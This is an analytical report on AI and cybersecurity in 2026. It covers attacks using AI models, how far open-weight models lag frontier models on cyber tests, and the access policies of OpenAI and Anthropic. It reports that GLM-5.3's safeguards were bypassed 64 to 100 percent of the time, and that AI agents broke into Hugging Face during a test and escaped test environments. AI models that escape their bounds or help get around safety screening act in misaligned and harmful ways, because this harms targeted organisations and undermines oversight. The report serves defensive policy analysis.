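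The most serious confirmed attacks were on such devices. Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) describes an apparently Chinese campaign that the security company discovered on 25 October. The attackers had gained full control of 25 servers running a large vendor's firewall software in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. They then focused on three servers in an environment affiliated with the US government and stole passwords there. PHP2Shell alone did not give them full control, so they combined it with a Linux flaw. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026) covers the firewall maker's report of attacks on its products. Arghire reported that no WordPress site had been compromised.

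Dream found Claude Code and an AI platform for attackers on the group's infrastructure, so AI probably played some part, but finding the software there isn't enough to determine which steps it carried out or how much time it saved. The attackers also tested their exploit in a lab and adapted it to specific versions of the firewall. For a few carefully chosen victims, the flaws were as dangerous as the warnings had suggested, and the break-ins had already happened by 26 October.

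The early distribution of fixes protected many large hosts, which is one explanation for why attacks on ordinary websites failed. Tsai relays another from the computer scientist Steve Bagley, that the attack has to hit the same slot on a server repeatedly, and on a busy website other visitors' requests keep changing the order. This obstacle is not permanent. Dan Guido, head of the security company Trail of Bits, said his team had an exploit that worked on standard servers under load but did not release it. Less careful people with a similar exploit could have caused far more damage.

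In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the security industry had overreacted. There were few known victims compared with the alarm. But on 21 October, website owners couldn't have known that most exploits would prove unreliable, and waiting a week to find out would have been unwise. On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another PHP flaw that could again let attackers run commands on a server, so organizations that had patched in October had to start over.

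## How long defenders may keep the better models

OpenAI's April warning was mainly about defenders' lead in AI rather than their response time. OpenAI based it on two claims in the action plan: attackers already get useful help from mid-tier models, and frontier cyber capability will soon spread beyond a few American laboratories.

Attackers' success with Anthropic's less capable models in 2026 supports the first claim. But attackers gain less from a better model becoming free as they become able to do more with ordinary ones. The defenders' lead matters most for harder work, especially finding unknown flaws in well-maintained software and writing exploits for them.

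### How the capability spreads

The simplest way for attackers to get a capable model is through an open-weight release, which the developer can't undo. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model at the center of the debate since August 2026, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That is far too many to run on an ordinary laptop, but a criminal can rent servers that are powerful enough.

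Competing developers can also reach the frontier through their own work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) explains that Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's ability to find vulnerabilities by having it practice cyber tasks in controlled environments. Laboratories outside the United States can use that method too, though American ones have more computing power. Pukar Hamal, head of SecurityPal AI, argued in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacks the advanced chips and data needed for a competitive frontier model. So far, such shortages seem to have delayed Chinese developers by months rather than years.

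A developer that is behind can catch up faster through distillation, in which it sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This requires access to the stronger model but not to its weights. Refusals and account bans make distillation harder, as does limiting access to vetted users.

Anyone who stole the weights would have the frontier model immediately. In the plan, OpenAI cited leaks, theft and distillation as reasons to tighten its internal security, and treated its own staff as a possible source of risk. The Russian-speaking criminal who tried to get an unreleased Claude model failed. A thief who succeeded might keep it secret, and so might a government that had trained a strong model of its own. Comparisons with open-weight models would miss both the stolen model and the government's, so defenders may have a much shorter lead over the best-equipped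 states than over ordinary criminals.

### The open-weight lag

Evaluators estimate the lead by giving frontier and open-weight models the same cyber tests and comparing dates:

Open-weight lag = date an open-weight model reaches a score − date a frontier model first reached it

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate in July 2026. Its paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, describes two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The other is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

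Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on 16 June 2026. On the short tasks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February, according to Edwards and Emberson (2026), *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. That is a lag of 131 days, or 4.3 months. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, which is a lag of 204 days, or 6.7 months.

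The longer figure is more relevant to an attacker who wants to automate a whole break-in, but UK AISI considers it weaker evidence because the institute had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model can also stall on a long attack because it loses track of its plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

Evaluators using other tests got similar results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), also matched the model's cyber ability to that of Opus 4.6. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* compared models by how long human experts need for the tasks the models can complete. According to the newsletter *Import AI 452*, the study included 291 new tasks, and ten professional hackers calibrated the time estimates. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*,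 used an index from the research organization Epoch AI that combines many cyber benchmarks.

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Models released January to September 2025 | Internal cyber tests | 6 to 10 months |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5 (February 2026) | Tasks rated by human completion time | 5.7 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short tasks | 4.3 months |
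| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Simulated network | 6.7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Four cyber benchmarks combined | About 4 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Index of many benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of the lag in 2026 range from about four to seven months. UK AISI's figures show it shrinking since 2025, but the most recent estimate in the table is one of the longest and comes from different tests, so a steady decline through 2026 is hard to establish. Open-weight models also seem to trail further in security than in general ability, where Edwards and Emberson found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

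Some of these figures may understate the lag, because developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on material from public tests. *How far behind are open models* compared general abilities on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. CAISI's two main cyber tests are public. On a software engineering test that CAISI had kept private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, whose cyber performance it had matched.

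The lag can also change suddenly, because it depends on the best open-weight model. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered Kimi K3, a new model from Moonshot, another Chinese developer. It scored 32.2 percent overall, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, as reported by Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. An estimate of the lead based on Kimi K3 would have needed revising three weeks later, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

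### How much a few months are worth

A five-month lead matters more when models are improving quickly. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, frontier models with a lead of four to seven months can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight models can.

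The lag in months can shrink while the difference in ability stays the same. If the length of the tasks that frontier models can handle doubles every eight months, a model eight months behind can handle tasks half as long. If the doubling time falls to four months, a model only four months behind has that same disadvantage. The shorter lag still gives defenders less time to repair their systems before attackers get a given ability.

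Defenders also can't use a lag measured in June to predict when open-weight models will catch up with that month's frontier. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, did much better than expected from the earlier trend. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the whole 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11. UK AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump.

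In September 2026, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that attackers now had access to models with abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview. Z.ai had planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so attackers would have had such a model less than five months after Mythos Preview appeared in April. Lee and Barry scored GLM-5.3 level with the frontier of six or seven months earlier. Counted back from the end of August, that frontier dates to roughly February, two months before Mythos Preview.

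Both accounts could be partly right, because GLM-5.3 may be able to build the same kind of exploit as Mythos Preview but succeed less often. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had defended its own restricted release as a way to give defenders a head start, so Epoch AI's estimate is safer for planning.

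Open-weight models also give attackers advantages besides ability. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that criminals could benefit from private AI agents at many stages of their work, with no company watching. GLM-5.2 never refused CAISI's ten exploit-writing tasks, although it refused most openly malicious requests.

Z.ai added more safeguards to GLM-5.3, including request screening and training to reject malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time.

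Open-weight models also save attackers money. An attempt at the simulated network cost UK AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, it would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 71 with V4-Pro. The extra attempts help a good deal with a step the model completes once in 20 tries, but not with one it can never complete.

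### What help the models received

An attacker who wants to use an unknown flaw has to find it and then write an exploit for it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that most cyber benchmarks mainly test writing exploits. A weaker model can look much closer to the frontier if someone has already found the flaw.

ExploitBench, one of CAISI's tests, gives a model a vulnerable version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The model also gets the patch for the flaw, which reveals the faulty code. It then has to build the most powerful exploit it can, and scores points for each stage it reaches, from triggering a crash to running its own commands. Even when shown the faulty code, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent across 41 flaws, compared with 40.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview.

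GLM-5.3 did better with similar help. When the developers of an open-source program fix a flaw, the corrected code often becomes public before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for the Firefox browser. The model turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The exploits required only one click from the victim.

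This help is realistic, since attackers can read the public code too. The experiment shows that GLM-5.3, a freely available model, is already good enough for attacks between the publication of a fix and the installation of the update, so defenders can no longer count on having better AI to protect them during that time. It does not show that GLM-5.3 can replace Mythos Preview for finding unknown flaws, because it did not have to find one.

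There is less evidence on whether weaker models can find the same flaws on their own. In June, Axios reported that researchers could already find many of the same bugs as Mythos without using models like it, and that Aisle, a security company, claimed its own system of AI agents had outperformed Mythos in several tests. But Aisle was comparing a whole system with a model, and its engineers may have built in a lot of expertise about where to look and how to check a finding. A criminal who downloads a model does not automatically get that expertise.

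GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios. That is a strong result, but someone has already confirmed that every flaw in the test exists. A model searching a large program for new flaws also has to decide when to stop looking and which of its findings are false alarms.

### OpenAI's forecasts from August to October

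On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. The most capable models were therefore improving just as open-weight models were catching up with those from the spring.

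Ten days later, in his essay on the defender's window, Brockman wrote that several companies had released open-weight models with cyber capabilities "only a few months behind the frontier." UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months, published in July, supports him, although seven months is longer than "a few" usually means. He also expected a model due at the end of August to make the threat considerably worse. He did not name it, but the date fits GLM-5.3.

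Much of Brockman's urgency came from an incident in July. During a test, OpenAI models other than Astra broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open-weight models. Brockman wrote that the AI agents had combined several weaknesses, including unknown flaws and leaked login details, and that OpenAI had underestimated its models' real-world cyber capabilities.

The incident is better evidence of what frontier agents can do than any benchmark, because Hugging Face is a real company with working defenses. It is weaker evidence about criminals, since no attacker was directing the agents. It also shows how uncertain estimates of the lag are. The real lag is longer than the measured one if evaluators underestimate frontier models, and shorter if they underestimate open-weight models. UK AISI believes it probably underrated the open-weight models slightly, because it made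 no special effort to elicit their best performance. Such underestimates can be large. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* found that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks more than three times as long when it was allowed to work longer on those it had failed.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The critic has a point about hospitals, but Hugging Face's experience shows that defenders can also download a strong model when it becomes free, so they lose less than the lag suggests.

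OpenAI made its clearest forecast in an August open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in "the coming months" as models around the world improve. The letter gives no starting figure, target or date, so a reader could defend the forecast after almost any outcome. In October, OpenAI still called the window limited.

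OpenAI's chart of the window plots cyber capability against time, with lines for frontier models, defenders and open-weight models. It illustrates the idea that defenders can stay ahead of attackers who rely on open-weight models. Neither axis has numbers, so readers cannot use the chart to work out how many months are left or how fast the lead is shrinking.

### Whether attacks have increased

By early December 2026, there was good evidence, much of it from Anthropic's September report, that some attacks had become more sophisticated. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, adds that by mid-August suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organizations in an Asian country. Most of these attacks began before OpenAI published its letter, so they support the letter's description of the threat better than its forecast.

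It is much less clear whether attacks have become far more widespread, because the best regular counts end too early. Even CrowdStrike's, which showed only a slight rise in intrusions, stop in June 2026, before GLM-5.3's weights were public. The PHP flaws of October gave attackers with strong free models a chance to cause widespread damage, but there were few known victims.

The number of disclosed software flaws did rise sharply after the announcement of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described as a sign that AI was finding vulnerabilities at scale. Defenders probably found many of these flaws, since Fasano and colleagues credit Anthropic's partners with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Each fix leaves attackers one fewer flaw to discover, but publishing it also shows them where the flaw was. The Firefox experiment suggests that they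 can now turn some of those fixes into exploits for about $1,000. An increase in attacks may therefore appear first among organizations that are slow to install updates.

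## The argument from the warning to broad access

A reader can accept everything OpenAI said about attackers and still disagree about who should get the strongest security models. To get from its warning to its policy, OpenAI also had to make claims about how the technology spreads and who benefits from it. It did not set the argument out step by step, but the action plan and its posts from the same spring contain these five premises:

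1. Attackers already gain from AI.
2. They do not need frontier models to do so.
3. Frontier cyber capability will spread beyond a few American laboratories anyway.
4. Many defenders with better models gain more than attackers do.
5. Vetting keeps misuse low enough.

OpenAI concluded that developers should quickly give advanced models to many vetted defenders, in tiers, with the strictest checks for the most powerful or permissive versions. It called this "controlled acceleration" and rejected both unrestricted release and access for only a few selected organizations.

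Under controlled acceleration, the developer monitors how defenders use a model and can cut their quotas, lower their tier or withdraw access. This rules out publishing the weights but does not determine how many defenders the developer admits, which could be 500 or 500,000.

### Attacks with ordinary models

The claim that attackers already gain from AI is the safest of the five, mainly because of what Anthropic and Google have reported. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* mentions two more cases, both from February 2026. Bloomberg reported that a hacker had used Claude to steal millions of taxpayer and voter records from the Mexican government, and Amazon said Russian hackers had used AI tools to breach over 600 firewalls. Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos Preview, so these cases suggest that attackers can do serious harm with less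 capable models.

If ordinary models are enough for such attacks, OpenAI could fairly say that withholding frontier models does not stop them. But then the attacks also do not prove that defenders need frontier models. A company whose employee gave away a password needs better login checks, and a company with an outdated server needs to update it. OpenAI itself wrote that attackers benefit from aging systems, inconsistent patching and insecurely designed software. In its August open letter, OpenAI advised organizations to use cheaper models for broad coverage and save frontier models for the hardest problems.

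A better reason to give defenders the stronger model is that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to fix them all. Suppose a program has ten flaws. An ordinary model has a 30 percent chance of finding each one, and a frontier model has a 90 percent chance. The defender searches first and fixes every flaw found, then an attacker searches with an ordinary model. The table gives the attacker's chance of finding at least one remaining flaw. The last column assumes instead that ordinary models always find the same three easy flaws, which the frontier model also finds.

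| Defender's model | Each search finds flaws at random | Ordinary models always find the same three flaws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 100% |
| Ordinary | 91% | 0% |
| Frontier | 26% | 0% |

Against an attacker with an ordinary model, a defender is much safer with a frontier model if searches find flaws at random. But if ordinary models keep finding the same flaws, the defender is just as safe with an ordinary model, because the defender has already fixed everything the attacker could find.

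The evidence is mixed on which is closer to the truth. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms when it scanned curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data that several AI tools had reportedly scanned before. This suggests that weaker tools had already found most of the flaws there. Aisle reported that small open-weight models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had publicized, but recognizing a flaw in a piece of code is easier than finding it in a whole program.

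The system around a model also matters. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that weaker models in purpose-built systems have outperformed stronger ones. A defender with an ordinary model and good engineers may therefore do better than one with a frontier model but no time to set it up.

Ordinary models were much further behind at writing exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's models on known flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs website code. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. However, the test left out some of Firefox's protections, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws, according to the system card, Anthropic's technical report on the model. Even so, withholding Mythos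 Preview could have prevented attacks that ordinary models could not yet support.

### Anthropic's case for a small circle

Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could give working exploits to people without expertise. Carlini and colleagues reported that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this kind of ability was a primary reason for the restricted release. They were most concerned that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine them into a complete attack.

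Anthropic expected attackers' advantage to be temporary. Carlini and colleagues compared language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs until something crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but they are now an essential tool for defenders. The researchers expected the same of language models in the long run. In the short term, they wrote, attackers could benefit more "if frontier labs aren’t careful about how they release these models."

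The researchers had particular reason for caution in April, because software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. If Anthropic had sold the model to everyone that month, attackers could have searched for the same flaws while almost all of them were still open. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the restriction on these grounds in *Claude Mythos*, saying he expected chaos if anyone with a credit card could use the model.

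Anthropic therefore started with about 50 organizations whose software many others depend on. It promised them and other participants up to $100 million in usage credits, and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations. It had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted users to be able to deploy models of this class at scale once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the company had never formally planned a general release of this version. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risks, did not require it to limit access.

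The system card shows why more users would have meant more risk. Anthropic monitored its partners' requests for signs of misuse but did not block any, so that defenders could work freely. It justified this by citing the "very limited and targeted nature" of the release. For a general release, it planned to block requests for things like computer worms and most requests for exploits, which have some legitimate uses. To admit many more users, Anthropic would have had to either give an unblocked model to people it knew less well or add blocks that got in the way of real security work.

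People outside the small group allowed to use Mythos Preview may have gained access to it, even though the model was restricted. SingerLewak's *Anthropic’s Mythos Preview* (2026), a consultancy's overview, mentions reported unauthorized access involving an outside vendor. By 29 April, when OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic had not named the vendor or explained what had gone wrong.

### What a head start is worth

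Anthropic agreed with OpenAI that the capability would spread. In June, it predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. According to Anthropic's researchers, attackers had access to a comparable open-weight model, GLM-5.3, after about three months, though Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag suggests that GLM-5.3 was still somewhat weaker.

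OpenAI and Anthropic each used the spread of the technology to support its own policy, so that spread cannot settle their disagreement. OpenAI argued that as many defenders as possible should have good models before attackers do, while Anthropic argued that the makers of the most important software should fix its flaws first.

Either way, a head start helps only if defenders can use it. Suppose a water utility gets a frontier model five months before attackers get a similar one, and finds 40 flaws in its control systems in the first month. If the manufacturer supplies fixes within three months, the utility can install them in time. If the manufacturer takes a year, all 40 flaws will still be open when attackers get their model, although the utility can disconnect the most exposed machines. In June, Anthropic identified checking, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck, and CyberScoop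 cited a joint report by three security organizations that expected attackers' use of AI to overwhelm many defenders in the near term.

OpenAI's claim that the capability will spread is well supported, but it is a reason to rush access only for defenders who can act on what a model finds. Others may need money, staff and replacement equipment more urgently.

### Who gains from more defenders

Defenders have clearly gained from AI. In April, OpenAI said that Codex Security, its tool for finding and repairing flaws in code, had helped fix more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations and found 142 percent more than the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 percent more in May. It could not tell how much of the increase was due to Mythos Preview's skill and how much to a sudden rise in spending by Anthropic and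 others on the search. Palo Alto Networks, one of Anthropic's partners, said that in less than three weeks frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into systems).

But much of this evidence comes from Anthropic's small group of partners, so it supports Anthropic's policy at least as well as OpenAI's. To justify broad access, OpenAI has to show how much a thousandth defender adds beyond the first fifty. A browser maker that fixes a flaw protects everyone who uses the browser, while an accounting firm that scans its own website mainly protects its clients. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. The benefit per member probably falls quickly as a program grows.

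The best argument for a larger group comes from outside OpenAI. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier (2026) and David Lie pointed out that language models work best on software like that in their training data, such as major browsers and popular open-source projects. The models are probably worse at finding flaws in medical devices, industrial control systems or regional banking software. An attacker who knows one of these fields well could make up for the model's weakness, and Anthropic's engineers may not know enough to check such systems first. Schneier and Lie therefore wanted structured access for academic researchers and specialists in these fields, arguing that fifty companies could not replace the expertise of the whole research community.

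This argument supports admitting a wide range of experts, not necessarily as many people as possible. A program with 5,000 web developers and no medical device engineers would still leave hospitals exposed. The argument also doesn't require every at-risk organization to have direct access. OpenAI acknowledged that many smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the capacity to run frontier cyber models themselves, and planned to reach them through security companies and other intermediaries.

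Schneier and Lie also objected to a private company deciding alone whose systems to defend first. They called for independent audits, published performance figures and funded access for researchers, and expected regulation eventually. OpenAI had made a similar point three days earlier, writing that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." But OpenAI sets the criteria for its own program, so it decides who gets its models, even if it applies the criteria more consistently than a committee would. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described both companies as having this power, and reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

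### Misuse in a larger program

Every new member is another person who could misuse a model or lose control of an account. If each member has the same small chance *p* of doing so in a year, and the cases are independent, the chance of at least one case among *n* members is:

Chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table assumes that *p* is one in a thousand. Anthropic's circle had about 50 members in April and 200 in June. The row for 3,000 represents the "thousands" of individuals OpenAI wanted to admit. The row for 300,000 is based on Anthropic's statement in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations and people would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools.

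| Members | Expected cases per year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 300,000 | 300 | Almost 100% |

The real risk for the smaller circles is higher than the table shows, because a member like Microsoft may have many employees using the model. The risk for an open program may also be higher, since criminals have a reason to apply. Intermediaries also bring risks. Service providers use remote management tools to run their clients' computers, and abuse of those tools accounted for 26 percent of the threats detected on devices in a report by the security company Guardz, cited by TechInformed.

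A program with thousands of members therefore can't count on preventing all misuse. "Low enough" has to mean that the developer catches most cases early and that the remaining cases do less harm than the other members prevent. OpenAI has not published an estimate of either amount, so this is the least certain step in its argument. Vetting members also doesn't prevent accidents at the AI companies themselves. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reported on the August letter alongside incidents in which AI models had escaped test environments and breached several organizations.

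The harm from each case depends on what the attacker could have used instead. A criminal who gets into a vetted account benefits only to the extent that its model is better than the best one available elsewhere, and only until the developer closes the account. If ordinary models are nearly as useful for attacks, as OpenAI suggested, misuse of a frontier model adds little harm. But then OpenAI can't assume that the frontier model would greatly help defenders, unless it shows that they need it to find flaws that ordinary models miss.

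As open-weight models improve, restricting an older model also protects the public less, but it still hinders defenders just as much. In April, a stolen Mythos Preview account would have given a criminal abilities that no open-weight model offered. By September, GLM-5.3 offered some of them for free.

### How the two positions moved

OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted access from the start, but at first they restricted different things. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to ordinary customers with standard safeguards and kept GPT-5.5-Cyber to a limited preview. In May, it said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant only to refuse less than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. Anthropic kept its most capable model from the public.

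The difference was smaller for defenders who wanted the most permissive tools. The developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog in April that applying for OpenAI's best security tools did not seem "particularly different" from Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

Anthropic then came much closer to OpenAI's approach.

| 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| April | Expands TAC to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams; limits GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users | Gives Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations |
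| May and June | Recommends GPT-5.5 with TAC for most defenders; previews GPT-5.5-Cyber with a smaller group | Adds about 150 organizations; releases Fable 5 to the public with risky cyber work blocked |
| August | Publishes the open letter calling for wider trusted access | Puts Mythos 5 into security products; signs the letter |

With Fable 5, Anthropic made a Mythos-class model widely available and relied on blocking certain requests, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-5.5. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explained that access is riskiest when users can instruct the model directly. Someone who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert has far less chance to steer the model toward an attack. Anthropic could therefore give many more defenders the results of Mythos 5's work without giving them the model.

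In October, Anthropic also opened direct access to Mythos models to many more applicants. Its *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers. Individual researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply for the lowest, while Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest. This system closely resembles the tiered access OpenAI had recommended in April.

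In May, OpenAI expected to broaden access as it got better at verifying users and detecting misuse, but in August it paused some internal work with Astra until it could meet stricter security rules.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies supported the letter of 27 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) and Crellin. The signatories asked governments to help expand trusted access programs faster, and wrote that "no single company should control the future." Anthropic could sign this without admitting it had been wrong in April, because it had presented the small group with access as a starting point and had announced its own expansion six days before the letter. The letter also doesn't specify how many defenders to admit or when, the questions on which OpenAI and Anthropic had differed.

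By the end of 2026, the disagreement was mostly about timing. OpenAI wanted thousands of defenders in its program in April, while Anthropic wanted the makers of critical software to go first. Anthropic's order made sense while its partners were fixing the flaws that affected the most people, but each month of waiting also shortened everyone else's head start.

### The seller's interest

OpenAI sells the remedy it recommends, and every vetted defender is a potential customer. Anthropic has a similar interest. Once its partners use up their free credits, it charges them $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that Mythos Preview reads and $125 per million it writes. Fortune (2026) reported that some analysts saw the limited releases as marketing. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said much the same of Anthropic, comparing it to a company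 that announces it is about to drop a bomb on people and offers to sell them a shelter for $100 million.

A broad program brings in more customers, and a restricted one makes a product look powerful and exclusive. Either company could therefore have chosen its policy for profit, but a profit motive wouldn't make its argument false or help readers decide which policy is better.

Both companies gain if organizations believe they need frontier AI to protect themselves, so their agreement on this, even as rivals, is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts. The same applies to signatories of the August letter that sell security products or cloud services.

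Outside evidence supports part of what they say. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's abilities were not just hype. It estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend on tests that mostly measure exploit writing, but was much less sure how large the advance in finding flaws was. Schneier and Lie complained in April that Anthropic did not publish how often the model raised false alarms. Epoch AI later reported that curl's maintainers and Cloudflare, a large internet company, had seen few false alarms. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI and UK AISI so that government evaluators could test its abilities and safeguards.

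*Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* also warns that frightening language makes government intervention more likely. The US Commerce Department required a license for any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, to use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 for all users worldwide. A hospital that relied on the model for security would have lost access overnight, even if it had never misused it. Controlled acceleration has the same weakness, because defenders depend on a service that someone else can switch off.

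OpenAI's interest probably had the most influence on which remedies it emphasized. Many of the 2026 attacks began with stolen passwords or outdated systems. Organizations can do a lot to fix both problems without a frontier model. OpenAI mentioned these weaknesses in its plan but put access to its models first. Even its advice to use stronger passwords and multifactor login appears in a list of things ChatGPT can help with.

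## How OpenAI decides which defenders get access

A request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from a programmer who wants to fix the code or from a thief who has copied it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses this example to explain why the company launched TAC as a pilot on 5 February. A filter that checks only the wording will either block honest work or help some thieves, so OpenAI decided to check the person as well. By April, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), the company was shifting effort from restricting what its models can do to verifying who uses them.

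TAC is now part of Daybreak, the range of security products OpenAI introduced in May, and most of its current rules use the Daybreak name.

### What a cyber-permissive model is

OpenAI's ordinary models have two barriers against dangerous security requests. Separate software screens each request and can block it, and OpenAI trains the models to refuse some requests. TAC approval relaxes the screening. OpenAI has trained its cyber-permissive models further so that they refuse less.

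The first was GPT-5.4-Cyber, in April. OpenAI also trained it for binary reverse engineering, which means working out what a finished program does without its source code. A hospital could use this to check an X-ray machine's software for malware, since manufacturers rarely hand over the source. An attacker could use it to look for flaws in the same machine.

In May, OpenAI published examples of how its models answered the same request at different access levels. The user asked for a working exploit for React2Shell, the website flaw from December 2025. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. With TAC, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. When the user then asked the models to run the exploit against a live web address, GPT-5.5 with TAC declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for the attack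 and tried it on the practice server.

In August, OpenAI measured how often its models respond to advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, lower TAC tier | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

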